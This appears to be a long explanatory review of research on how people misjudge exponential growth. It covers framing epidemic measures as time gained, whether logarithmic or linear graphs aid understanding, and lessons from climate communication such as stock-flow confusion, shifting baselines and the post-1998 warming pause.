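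The time-gained frame states a measure's benefit as how much longer the epidemic takes to reach a threshold. When Schonger and Sele asked for the benefit this way, the share of students who underestimated it fell by about 50 percentage points, however they had stated the growth. When they stated growth as doubling times, the median student gave the correct answer, 50 days.

The arithmetic shows why the question is easier. An epidemic that starts at 974 cases needs ten doublings to reach a million. The time this takes is

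time to threshold = doubling time × number of doublings

which is 30 days at the faster rate and 80 at the slower one. The measures gain the difference of 50 days, or five extra days for each of ten doublings. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current level, so mathematicians call this a logarithmic problem. Schonger and Sele cite anthropological evidence that people naturally use logarithmic scales, but add that this need not make logarithmic problems intuitive.

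A small mistake also distorts the answer less in the time version. A student who counts eight doublings instead of ten will expect a million cases after 24 days without measures and 64 days with them, so she will put the gain at 40 days, which is 20% too low. If asked for the number of cases after thirty days, she will answer about 249,000, which is 75% too low. Each missed doubling subtracts a fixed number of days from her estimate of the time gained, but halves her estimate of the cases.

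The share of biased students counts errors in one direction only, so people who guessed wildly, with as many too high as too low, would score about 50%. On the time-gained questions, three of the four highest shares were between 42% and 54%, and all three came from students given daily percentages. Their typical estimate of the benefit was 60 days, which is too high. For them, asking about time seems mainly to have made the errors less one-sided. The evidence of real understanding comes from the students given doubling times, whose median answers were correct on all three questions and whose shares of biased answers were lower. Schonger and Sele conclude that combining doubling times with questions about time gained fully eliminates the bias in judging the measures. That is true of the median student, but 36% of the group still underestimated the time the measures would gain.

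Correct answers such as 30, 50 and 80 days are also round numbers that people might guess without much thought. Someone with no idea how long an epidemic takes to grow may well say "a month". An experiment with less round answers, such as 43 days, would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Two forecasts and the difference between them

Students typically underestimated the benefit of the measures even relative to their own forecasts. The benefit is the difference between two forecasts, so *Intuition and exponential growth*, which analyses the same data further, compares each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the gap between that student's own two forecasts. Students asked about the measures first typically put the benefit at 37% of the gap if they had daily percentages and 14% if they had doubling times. Among those who made the forecasts first, the figures were 69% and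 81%, respectively.

People seem to think of a measure's benefit as a difference between two futures only when something has made them picture both. This suggests that officials can explain the benefit better by stating both outcomes, a million cases or 13,000, though the experiment did not test this directly. An official who announces only that growth will fall from 26% to 9% a day leaves readers to answer the hardest of the three questions themselves.

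### Does it help to know about the bias?

Most of the students knew that people underestimate exponential growth. At the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele showed them the question about the unchecked epidemic again and asked how the other participants had answered it. Among those who had estimated numbers of cases, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group correctly said that most answers would be too low, although most of them had also guessed too low.

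However, the question was about other people, and a person can believe that a bias is common while feeling exempt from it. This would fit Levy and Tasoff's finding that students overrate their own answers. Students could also know the direction of the error without knowing its size. A student who suspects that 15,000 is too low may raise it only to 30,000.

Results on whether instruction helps are mixed, according to *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023). Explaining the bias reduced it among Lammers and colleagues' participants, but awareness of it did not help the Swiss students, and earlier attempts with tables and graphs had failed. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' own short lesson, for students in Vilnius, reduced mistakes in reading graphs of an epidemic, and computer science students learned more from it than language students did.

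The difference between general warnings and usable methods explains some of the conflict. The instruction that worked in 2020 included a doubling time, and the German students received an explicit rule for applying one. Foltice and Langer similarly found that students who could use the formula made smaller errors about savings. Schonger and Sele measured only awareness, which doesn't give people a way to calculate growth. They did not assign awareness at random, though, so their result is weaker evidence against teaching than it may appear.

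Another explanation for their success, Lammers and colleagues suggest, is that the virus mattered so much to people that they became ready to learn. They point to the Israelis who made smaller errors after years of high inflation. Later evidence does not favour this explanation. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite work in which changing the relevance of the topic made little or no difference to the bias. In a survey of 43 countries, people living where the epidemic was more advanced made larger errors than people living where there had so far been fewer than a hundred cases.

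### Do better estimates change what people do?

The 43-country survey also asked about behaviour. For *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) recruited 334 people on Mechanical Turk in March 2020. They showed participants three weekly case totals from real but unnamed countries and paid a bonus for accurate predictions of the next two weeks. On a logarithmic measure, the median participant missed 42% of the growth by the fourth week and 46% by the fifth. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the actual fifth-week totals averaged about 56,000, but the median prediction was 18,000. Participants who saw the three totals as numbers made smaller errors than those who saw them on a graph, as the Utrecht students had in the 1970s.

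People with a larger exponential growth bias reported washing their hands, wearing masks and following other safety advice less often, but the link was weak. The bias alone explained less than 1% of the variation in reported compliance, and the relationship was only marginally significant after Banerjee and colleagues controlled for age, income, education and other differences. The link with attitudes was clearer. People with a larger bias were more tolerant of others who broke the rules and more satisfied with their government's response.

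Nikolov, Pape and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior*, found a similar pattern among about 900 people in seven American states between May and July 2020. Those who misunderstood exponential growth reported less distancing, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education, cognitive skills and attitudes to risk. Demographic characteristics were stronger predictors. Republicans, white participants and people with higher incomes distanced less.

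Neither survey can show that the bias caused the behaviour, as both research teams acknowledge. Someone who does not take the virus seriously may also put less effort into predicting its spread. Both surveys relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour, and people may exaggerate how carefully they follow advice.

Experiments can test causation, but the 2020 experiments measured only support for the rules. Lammers and colleagues report significance levels for the increases in support but not their size. In the German study, students who had received help rated limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point approval scale, and the help predicted approval better than gender or political views did. It made no significant difference to approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time remote teaching. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone can see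 how contact limits slow a virus, while masks already had wide acceptance. The effect may also be due to chance, since they tested four measures and found an effect on only one. The usual correction for four tests requires p to be below 0.0125, which neither of their two tests on contact limits met (p = 0.037 and 0.013).

Participants in these experiments may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who has just read that most people underestimate the virus and is then asked to rate social distancing can work out which answer sounds better informed.

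There is no evidence on whether the time-gained frame increases support for a measure, because Schonger and Sele asked only for estimates. The frame might even make a measure less attractive. Fifty days of delay is the same benefit as 986,000 infections avoided within the month, but a reader could find the delay less impressive, particularly if the restrictions are to last nearly as long. Results for one kind of behaviour also may not apply to another. *Testing behaviour change with an artificial intelligence chatbot* reports adding an animation about exponential growth to a COVID-19 chatbot because nobody knew whether the message that encouraged distancing would also encourage people with symptoms to get tested.

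Nobody has yet combined these studies into an overall estimate. Berg and colleagues set out to review the research on infectious diseases, and by February 2022 they had read 50 articles in full and kept 11. They ruled out pooling the results statistically because the studies' methods and outcome measures differed too much. They planned to submit the review to a journal in June 2023. The University of Stavanger's *COVCOM* project page lists the review's protocol, but no finished review appears to have followed.

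### What officials and the press told the public

Swiss officials were already using part of the better wording. In a news article from Hochschule Luzern, the university in Lucerne where Schonger teaches, he and Sele said that the Federal Office of Public Health and the government's scientific task force often gave doubling times instead of growth rates, but that hardly anyone spoke of time gained. They thought the press probably mattered more than official statements, and Medical Xpress' *Grasping exponential growth* (2020) reports their impression that the media mostly focused on case numbers. They made these observations during the first lockdown and did not count articles.

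According to Jäckle and Ettensperger, German politicians constantly spoke of "exponential growth" and of the need to break the exponential curve, as though the public knew what that implied. The students in the experiment had heard the phrase for months and still needed help. Jäckle and Ettensperger recommend that anyone who uses it also give the number of infections to expect after one, two, three and four weeks, and show how this differs from linear growth. For the Swiss scenario without measures, those numbers would be about 4,900, 25,000, 125,000 and 630,000, compared with about 2,700, 4,500, 6,300 and 8,100 if the daily increase stayed the same as on the first day. None of the experiments gave people such a list, but it would spare them the steps that the stepwise groups worked through.

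In the Lucerne article, Schonger and Sele give an example sentence that combines the two changes that worked best. It says that because of the measures adopted that day, cases should double every eight days instead of every three, giving the country 50 more days before it reaches a million infections and time for further action.

This kind of sentence suits a measure that slows growth without stopping it. If infections begin to fall, they have no doubling time and never reach the threshold, so the benefit can't be expressed as a number of days. The delay also has to be useful. The article's examples are the time until a vaccine is ready and the point at which hospitals can take no more patients.

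## Do logarithmic graphs help?

In the spring of 2020, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* plotted the pandemic on a logarithmic axis, while the *Washington Post* and Vox used an ordinary (linear) axis. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) noted in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* that Ontario and British Columbia showed logarithmic graphs at press conferences, while Canadian news sites mostly published linear ones.

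In experiments, people read logarithmic graphs much less accurately than linear ones. Logarithmic graphs sometimes improve forecasts of fast growth, but they also tend to make an epidemic seem less serious.

### Reading the graph

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of how well people read these graphs. In April 2020 the researchers showed 2,074 Americans a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths so far, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis, chosen at random. They then asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. On the linear axis 84% answered correctly, and on the logarithmic axis only 41% did. Guessing at random would have given 50%, so the logarithmic graph misled people. Its line was flattening while the number of deaths added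 each day was still growing.

Some participants may have known the answer from the news, so Romano and colleagues asked a similar question about an invented infection. Their regression implies that 92% of those shown a linear axis answered correctly, compared with 10% of those shown a logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues traced the mistake to people reading a logarithmic axis as if it were linear. They showed 95 students in Vilnius graphs of fictional outbreaks in three countries and asked how many new cases Spain had on day 6. On the logarithmic axis, the point lay halfway between the lines marked 100 and 1,000, which means about 316 cases (100 × √10). Only 42% chose the correct option, 300, compared with 86% on the linear axis, and many of the others chose 500. When the students had to say in which of two periods Spain's daily cases had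 risen more, 52% of those with the logarithmic graph thought the rises were equal, which would have been true if the axis were linear.

Studying a mathematical subject did not prevent this mistake. Computer science students chose 500 more often than language students (62% against 31%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite a study in which professional ecologists interpreted linear graphs more accurately than logarithmic ones.

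Many people remain unsure about logarithmic graphs even after an explanation. Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, described linear and logarithmic graphs to 265 Americans who had just judged one kind. Only 43% could then pick out the main feature of a logarithmic graph, and a quarter could not say which kind they had seen.

### Forecasting the next values

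The argument for logarithmic axes is that they help people forecast, because people extend straight lines well. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested this in Salzburg with 122 volunteers recruited through social media. They first explained logarithmic axes to everyone. Each volunteer then saw twenty graphs of an invented virus's first 20 days and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Growth averaged between 31% and 38% a day, slowing gradually, and the correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 cases.

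Hutzler and colleagues also varied where the axis ended. Some graphs stopped at 1,000, which suited the data, and others continued to 10,000, as they would to fit a country with a more advanced epidemic. For the three fastest viruses, the linear axis that ended at 10,000 gave the worst forecasts, because it squeezed the early growth into the bottom of the graph. On the logarithmic axis, the endpoint made no difference. At 31% growth, forecasts on the logarithmic axis were close to correct, and at 34% they were still better than those on the linear axis. Judging from the test statistic, the logarithmic axis had a moderate effect across all the graphs, raising forecasts by about half the standard deviation of the changes in individual participants' forecasts.

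Ciccione and colleagues also found, in their scatterplot experiment, that people underestimated exponential growth less when the graph had a logarithmic axis, or when it showed a smooth curve instead of scattered points. They could explain the errors by assuming that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one, which rises less steeply in the long run. Jones had proposed a similar polynomial for number series in the 1970s.

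Other experiments found no advantage, or found that the logarithmic axis made forecasts worse.

| Experiment | Forecast | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutzler and colleagues | Invented virus, 10 days ahead | Too low | Close at 31% growth, better than linear at 34% |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Invented outbreak on day 10 (correct answer 640) | About 350 on average | About 1,100 on average |
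| Romano and colleagues | American deaths one week ahead (actual figure 54,256) | 63,429 on average | 71,250 on average |
| Ryan and Evers, 266 people | Real cases in four countries, 1 to 10 days ahead | Smaller average error | Average error about 14,000 cases larger |
| Ryan and Evers, 403 people | Invented exponential outbreak, 1 to 10 days ahead | Smaller average error | Average error about 900 cases larger |

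Ryan and Evers's two results are weaker than they look. Their preregistered analysis found no difference between the axes in either experiment. They switched to another because the planned one kept extreme answers and ignored that each person made several forecasts. Those are good reasons, but Ryan and Evers chose the new analysis after collecting the data. A later experiment with 891 people supports the two results, since errors were larger on the logarithmic axis for each of its four countries. Across both axes, about three-quarters of the forecasts in the first two experiments were too low. The logarithmic axis mostly made forecasts more scattered, without pushing them consistently up or down.

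### Why the forecasts disagree

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the studies conflict because they set different tasks, and that linear axes are better for describing a graph while logarithmic axes are better for predicting from it. This explains part of the conflict. In their own study, 96% of students who saw the logarithmic graph correctly judged that Czech cases would follow Spain's path rather than Finland's, compared with 60% of those who saw the linear graph. But Romano and colleagues and Ryan and Evers also asked for predictions, and people did worse with the logarithmic axis in both studies.

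Whether a logarithmic graph helps probably depends on how much growth people have to forecast. Romano and colleagues asked about a single week, in which American deaths rose by 39%. Over so short a period, a straight line on a linear graph is a good forecast. In the Salzburg experiment, the fastest virus grew at least tenfold in the ten days that participants had to forecast, and a straight line would miss most of that growth. Romano and colleagues presented their results to a general audience in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020). One reader suggested that people might do better with the logarithmic graph if asked about four weeks ahead, and the team agreed that other questions could give different results.

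A numerical forecast also requires reading the axis, so someone can extend the line correctly and still get the wrong number. The same reader pointed out that the American logarithmic graph had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000, where every sensible answer lay. Romano and colleagues think the high number at the top of the axis may have pushed estimates up. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' question about Spain and Finland required no numbers, which may be why people did so well on it with the logarithmic axis.

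The scoring method matters too. If the correct answer is 1,000, a guess of 2,000 is wrong by 1,000 cases and a guess of 500 by only 500, although each is off by a factor of two. In Vilnius, the average forecast was 1.7 times too high on the logarithmic axis and 1.8 times too low on the linear axis. The logarithmic axis therefore had the larger error in cases, but the two were about equal in proportional terms. Ryan and Evers counted errors in cases, which penalises high guesses more than low ones. That may help explain the result of their first experiment, where the logarithmic axis produced more high guesses, but not the second, where it produced fewer.

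The second experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the Salzburg study, since it also used an invented outbreak and forecasts of up to ten days. However, the Salzburg volunteers had logarithmic axes explained to them beforehand. They were also young and well educated, while Ryan and Evers recruited from Mechanical Turk. No experiment has varied the explanation and the sample separately, so either could explain the different results.

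There is little evidence that logarithmic axes help people compare growth rates, although this should be what they do best. When Ryan and Evers asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double, people were about as accurate with a linear axis as with a logarithmic one. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024), in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, used a task without numbers. They showed people twenty small graphs of exponential data, nineteen drawn from one curve and one from a curve that bent either more or less sharply, and asked which looked most different. Each axis had a slight advantage for some pairs of curves.

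### Judging how serious it is

Ryan and Evers also asked the 265 Americans to rate the epidemics on seven-point scales. People who saw a logarithmic graph rated the speed of growth at 4.5 on average, compared with 5.3 for people who saw the same data on a linear graph. The type of graph made less difference to ratings of danger (5.7 for logarithmic, 5.9 for linear) and of the need to close businesses and keep people at home (5.2 for logarithmic, 5.4 for linear).

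The experiment with 891 people found the same pattern. Ryan and Evers's regression coefficients appear to measure half the gap between the groups. If so, the logarithmic axis lowered danger ratings by about 0.2 points when the graph showed one country and by about 0.5 when it also showed the ten countries with the most cases. This is a problem for designers, who often choose a logarithmic axis to fit many countries on one graph.

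People seem to respond to the slope on the page. In a further experiment, Ryan and Evers compared countries whose logarithmic lines were still straight with countries whose lines had begun to bend. The countries with bending lines received lower ratings, which is reasonable because their growth was slowing. But the logarithmic axis lowered ratings for both groups, even though growth had slowed in only one.

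Romano and colleagues' participants forecast more deaths when they saw the logarithmic graph, but they reported slightly less worry about the health crisis. They may have read the flattening line as a sign that the worst would soon be over. The evidence for reduced worry is weak, because the unadjusted difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The choice of axis also had no detectable effect on views about closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax to supply masks.

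Romano and colleagues report significant effects on all of these after adjusting for other variables, including whether participants had answered the graph questions correctly. Those answers depended heavily on which axis participants had seen. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can create differences that the random assignment did not produce, so the unadjusted results are the safer guide.

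Sevi and colleagues found that neither linear nor logarithmic graphs had an effect. In early April 2020, they surveyed 2,500 Canadians and showed a third of them a linear graph, a third a logarithmic graph and a third no graph. The three groups gave the same level of support for staying at home and expected to return to work at about the same time. Support had little room to rise, since 54% of people chose the maximum of 10. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds, or had seen so many graphs of both kinds that they learned nothing from one more.

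These results fit together if an axis influences impressions of the data more than it influences settled opinions. Ryan and Evers asked mainly about the country on the graph, often a foreign one that people knew little else about. When they asked Americans about their own behaviour, the effect of the axis depended on the wording. It made no difference to whether people said they would wear masks and limit contact, but those who saw a linear graph were more inclined to say they would do these things more than they already did.

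Explaining logarithmic graphs also helps, but only partly. Ryan and Evers showed some people a video of under two minutes about logarithmic graphs and others a video about painting. Judging by the coefficients for the 739 people who passed the attention checks, the explanation roughly halved the gap in growth ratings between linear and logarithmic axes, from about 0.7 points to 0.3.

### Choosing and labelling an axis

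A linear axis suits questions about amounts, such as how many cases there are now or which week added the most, while a logarithmic axis suits questions about the growth rate, such as whether growth is slowing or whether one country is following another's path. A logarithmic axis is better for forecasts only when the quantity is likely to multiply several times over and readers know how the axis works. Ryan and Evers's preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, advises public communicators to use logarithmic graphs only when necessary.

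Sometimes a linear axis cannot show the trend at all, as in charts of AI capabilities. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 1,200-fold in six years, so on a linear chart ten centimetres tall the starting point would be less than a tenth of a millimetre above zero. On a logarithmic chart readers would see the steady trend but might miss how large the latest increase was. The experiments used epidemics, so applying them to AI charts is an inference.

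For anyone who does not want to use a linear graph alone, Romano and colleagues recommend showing linear and logarithmic graphs side by side. None of these studies tested this. Romano and colleagues considered adding a group that saw both graphs, but they decided to keep the other two groups larger and expected that people would rely on the linear graph. If they are right, adding the logarithmic graph would do no harm but would teach most readers little about the growth rate. A designer could make it more useful by titling each graph with the question it answers, such as "How many cases are there?" and "How fast are cases growing?".

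The labels on a logarithmic axis deserve the most care. Many charts mark only 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so readers have to guess the values in between. Someone who reads the midpoint between 100 and 1,000 as if the axis were linear will say 550, which is 74% above the correct value of 316. The error is much smaller if the axis marks each doubling (100, 200, 400, 800). The midpoint between 200 and 400 is 283, and a linear reading gives 300, which is only 6% too high. The lines are also evenly spaced, so readers can count the doublings between two dates. This works for ranges up to about a thousandfold, which needs about ten lines. Wider ranges need a line at every second doubling.

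No experiment has tested doubling marks, but Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested something similar. After students had answered the questions once, the researchers explained the logarithmic axis in two slides, added labels and gridlines between the powers of ten, and asked the questions again. The share of computer science students who read Spain's cases correctly rose from 35% to 89%, while the share of language students rose only from 50% to 58%. On the question of when cases had risen more, both groups started at 42% correct, and computer science students improved to 96% and language students to 73%. All the students got both the lesson and the new labels, and nobody answered twice without them, so the separate effects of the labels and of answering a second time are unknown.

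The doubling time should also appear in words beside the line, because the students in Schonger and Sele's study made much better forecasts from doubling times than from daily percentages. A note such as "cases double every three days" gives readers the growth rate even if they don't read the axis.

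## What has climate communication learned about conveying rates of change?

A doubling time doesn't suit a graph of global temperature, because temperature rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. If the concentration grows by a steady percentage each year, the world warms by a steady amount. Since the 1970s it has warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade on average, according to *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026). Extending that trend in a straight line gives a sensible forecast for the next decade or so, but the same method fails badly in the early weeks of an epidemic.

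Exponential growth bias explains little of the trouble people have understanding climate change. Many people confuse the carbon dioxide the world emits each year with the amount that has built up in the air. They also get used to gradual warming, and can mistake a few unusual years for a change in the trend.

### Emissions and the bathtub

The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, meaning an accumulated amount. Emissions are a flow that adds to it, while oceans and plants remove some of it. Similarly, a bathtub that takes in 10 litres of water a minute and loses 5 gains 5 litres a minute for as long as the tap stays at the same setting. Cutting the inflow by a quarter makes the water rise half as fast, and the water stops rising only when the inflow is cut by half.

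Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether well-educated adults could apply this reasoning to the atmosphere. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about three-fifths of whom had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, a non-technical description of the climate system stating that emissions were about twice as large as natural removal. The students estimated how much carbon dioxide oceans and plants would remove in future, then drew the path emissions would have to follow for the concentration to level off. Of these drawings, 84% broke the rules of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds of the students thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like saying a bath can fill faster than it drains and never overflow.

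Drawing a curve is an unusual task, which may have caused some of the errors. But the students had already estimated removal themselves, so they only had to bring emissions down to meet it.

Most of them seem to have assumed that the stock must follow the same pattern as the flow, so that if emissions level off, the concentration will too. People can make the same mistake about public finances. A smaller deficit still adds to the debt, and only a surplus reduces it. But the American federal deficit and the national debt rose together in the decades after 1950, with a correlation of 0.84, so it is natural to suppose that cutting the deficit would cut the debt.

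Sterman and Booth Sweeney linked the error to a contradiction in opinion surveys, where most Americans called climate change a serious risk but thought deep cuts in emissions could wait. Waiting makes sense if the concentration responds to emissions immediately. The experiment did not show that the error causes this opinion, and some people may dislike the cost of cutting emissions.

The bathtub comparison is probably only a partial remedy, because people misjudge accumulation even in problems about bathtubs and bank accounts. It gives them a picture but does not make them compare inflow with outflow. Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, argued more generally that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, would do its job better if it understood its audiences' mental models.

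Readers could easily make this mistake with current figures. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that closely follows the IPCC's methods, gives estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, industry and land use that add up to 43.2 billion tonnes for 2024 and, provisionally, 43.0 billion for 2025. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty, so a newspaper could fairly report that emissions had stopped growing. A second sentence could prevent the mistake by adding that the world put about as much carbon dioxide into the air in 2025 as in 2024.

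### Getting used to warmer weather

Even people who understand the physics may not notice the warming, because their idea of normal weather changes too. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measures how quickly this happens, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, the researchers counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for that week in 1981–1990.

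People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but only while it was new. In the coldest quarter of the data, weeks 3 °C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did so in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. The extra comment on unusual heat faded even faster, though this estimate is less precise and covers only humid places. Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

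The weather still affected people after they had stopped commenting on it. Moore and colleagues also used software that scores positive and negative words to measure the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood was worse in extreme temperatures, and it was no better after five to ten years of exposure.

When people's idea of normal weather keeps shifting, it hides the total amount of warming. Suppose people compare this year with the weather of about five years ago. If the climate warms by r degrees a year, the difference is 5 × r. At the current global rate of roughly 0.27 °C per decade, that is about 0.14 °C, which is too small to feel. The difference would be the same after 3 °C of warming as after 1 °C if the rate stayed the same.

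Moore and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation with 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The United States becomes much warmer by 2100 relative to 1981–2010, but relative to the moving baseline, the typical year is only slightly warm, and 26% of years are colder than people have come to expect.

Climate Central's *How was this winter's cold perceived?* (2019) applied the same baseline to one American winter and concluded that people in 159 of 239 places perceived more cold weeks than the winter had. The figure appears to be calculated from temperature records, so it shows what the theory predicts but does not confirm the theory.

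Twitter posts measure what users find worth mentioning, which is different from what the public believes. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study doesn't show whether the loss of interest affects opinions about climate change, which also depend on politics and on how much people think scientists agree. The finding still gives writers a reason to state their baseline. Readers who have forgotten older winters can take "warmer than usual" to mean warmer than recent years, so a phrase like "warmer than the average winter of the 1980s" is clearer.

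### Whether the lake froze

A temperature graph shows decades at a glance, so readers don't have to rely on memory, but a slow rise among scattered points can still look unimpressive. In the preprint *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether yes-or-no data would make more of an impression. The preprint led to *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) in *Nature Human Behaviour*, but the figures that follow are from the preprint.

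In the main experiment, 766 Americans read about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph that showed only whether the lake froze each year. Liu and colleagues generated the graphs in pairs, so that both graphs in a pair had an equally strong trend relative to the scatter. A later experiment with 235 people used records from five real lakes. In both experiments, participants rated three things from 1 to 10.

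| Average rating | Townsville, temperature graph | Townsville, lake graph | Real lakes, temperature graph | Real lakes, lake graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake froze | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

People who saw the lake graph thought the temperature had changed more than did people who saw the temperature graph. For Townsville, the gap in the impact rating was about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The gap appeared again in a replication with 440 people. It also appeared when the temperature graph included a trend line, so it does not seem to arise because people overlook the rise.

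Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of sudden change. They asked 392 people whether the data contained a point of "pronounced deviation from the typical pattern". The underlying change was gradual in both graphs, but 73% of those who saw a lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who reported such a point also gave higher impact ratings.

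A statistical model for detecting sudden shifts made the same mistake. With temperatures, the model treats the average and the scatter as separate quantities, so it can attribute a slow drift to scatter. Yes-or-no data on freezing have no separate measure of scatter, because the chance of freezing also determines the amount of variation. The model is therefore more likely to treat a cluster of ice-free winters as a break.

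Frozen lakes may also appeal to people's feelings, since they bring skating to mind. Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 people by labelling the same yes-or-no graph either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29 °F" and "Below 29 °F". The freezing labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but both versions produced similar ratings when it was clear.

The lake graph may be misleading, because part of its effect seems to come from readers seeing a jump that isn't there. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, an environmental news site, "We are not hoodwinking people", and both graphs do represent the same warming. The ratings also have no right answer. Schonger and Sele could check their students' estimates of infections against a correct figure, but no such figure exists for Townsville's troubles, so a rating of 7.5 can't be called more accurate than one of 6.6.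 The experiments show that yes-or-no graphs increase concern, but not whether they improve understanding.

The graph also works only when temperatures are near the threshold for freezing. Liu and colleagues set the chance of freezing at 50% in the middle of the period, where a little warming often changes whether the lake freezes, and for the real data they chose the five lakes with the strongest trends. On a colder lake that froze every year, several degrees of warming might not change the graph at all, and readers would conclude that nothing had happened. A designer could avoid this by also showing the temperatures, though the experiments did not test the two together.

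### The pause after 1998

The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures around the world for a year or so. For years afterwards, some public figures claimed that global warming had stopped in 1998. The underlying trend is 0.2 °C per decade. If an El Niño lifts one year by 0.2 °C, later years are unlikely to be hotter until about a decade has passed, so a graph that starts in the hot year will look flat even if the warming never slows.

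People do not necessarily fall for this when they see the data themselves. In *Popular Consensus* (2011), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky asked 200 people to extend a graph of global climate data. Some saw the figures labelled as temperatures and others as share prices, so that he could check whether opinions about climate change affected what people saw. They judged the trend to be rising whichever label they saw and whatever they thought about global warming. This fits Ciccione and colleagues' finding that people extend noisy linear trends accurately.

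Lewandowsky suggested that showing people the data could counter the claim that warming had stopped. His experiment supports this only indirectly, because it is easier to read a graph correctly than to keep believing that reading after a politician argues against it.

The claim was mistaken, but a spokesperson who replied that the slower warming needed no explanation would also have been wrong. The IPCC's 2013 report put the rate of warming at 0.05 °C per decade for 1998–2012, less than half the 0.12 °C per decade for 1951–2012. Researchers had good reason to ask whether the oceans were absorbing more of the heat and whether gaps in Arctic measurements were hiding some of the warming.

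Fifteen years were too few to show whether warming had slowed. The IPCC's range for the warming rate over 1998–2012 ran from −0.05 to 0.15 °C per decade, which included both zero warming and the long-term rate. Foster and Rahmstorf cite a detailed 2018 analysis which found that the slowdown was never statistically significant. The data therefore could not distinguish a slowdown from noise, but this does not prove that the underlying rate stayed the same.

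A comparison of ten-year averages would have been harder to misread than one of single years, because an El Niño affects a ten-year average much less. By that measure, the world had warmed in every decade since 1970.

### Is warming speeding up?

The same noise now makes it hard to judge the opposite claim. The years 2023 and 2024 were the hottest on record, and in 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued that warming had accelerated. Foster and Rahmstorf note that Hansen's team did not discuss whether the change was statistically significant. In 2024, Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues had looked for a change in the rate of warming since the 1970s, using data up to 2023, and found none that passed the usual 95% significance test.

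Foster and Rahmstorf repeated that analysis with 2024 included, and the result still fell short. They then subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun from each month's temperature. In the adjusted data, a line with one bend fitted better than a straight line, with over 99% confidence in all five temperature records they used. The bend came in 2013 or early 2014. A smooth curve also fitted better than the straight line, with over 98% confidence.

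The adjustment makes such a difference because the signal is small. If warming sped up from 0.20 to 0.36 °C per decade, the world would be only 0.16 °C warmer after ten years than without the speed-up. A single El Niño can shift one year's temperature by a similar amount.

In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, a commentary on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Lenssen (2026) calls the methods generally sound but thinks the confidence levels leave out an important uncertainty. Nobody can separate natural variation from the underlying trend exactly, but the tests treat the estimated separation as exact. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that their adjustment may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. When they left those two years out, only two of the five records still reached 95% confidence. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that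 Lund, a co-author of the 2024 analysis, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather were also cautious about the result.

Estimates of the current rate depend on the method, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Period | Warming per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Rahmstorf, long-term average | Since the 1970s | About 0.2 °C |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, smooth curve | At the end of the series, in 2024 | 0.25–0.29 °C |
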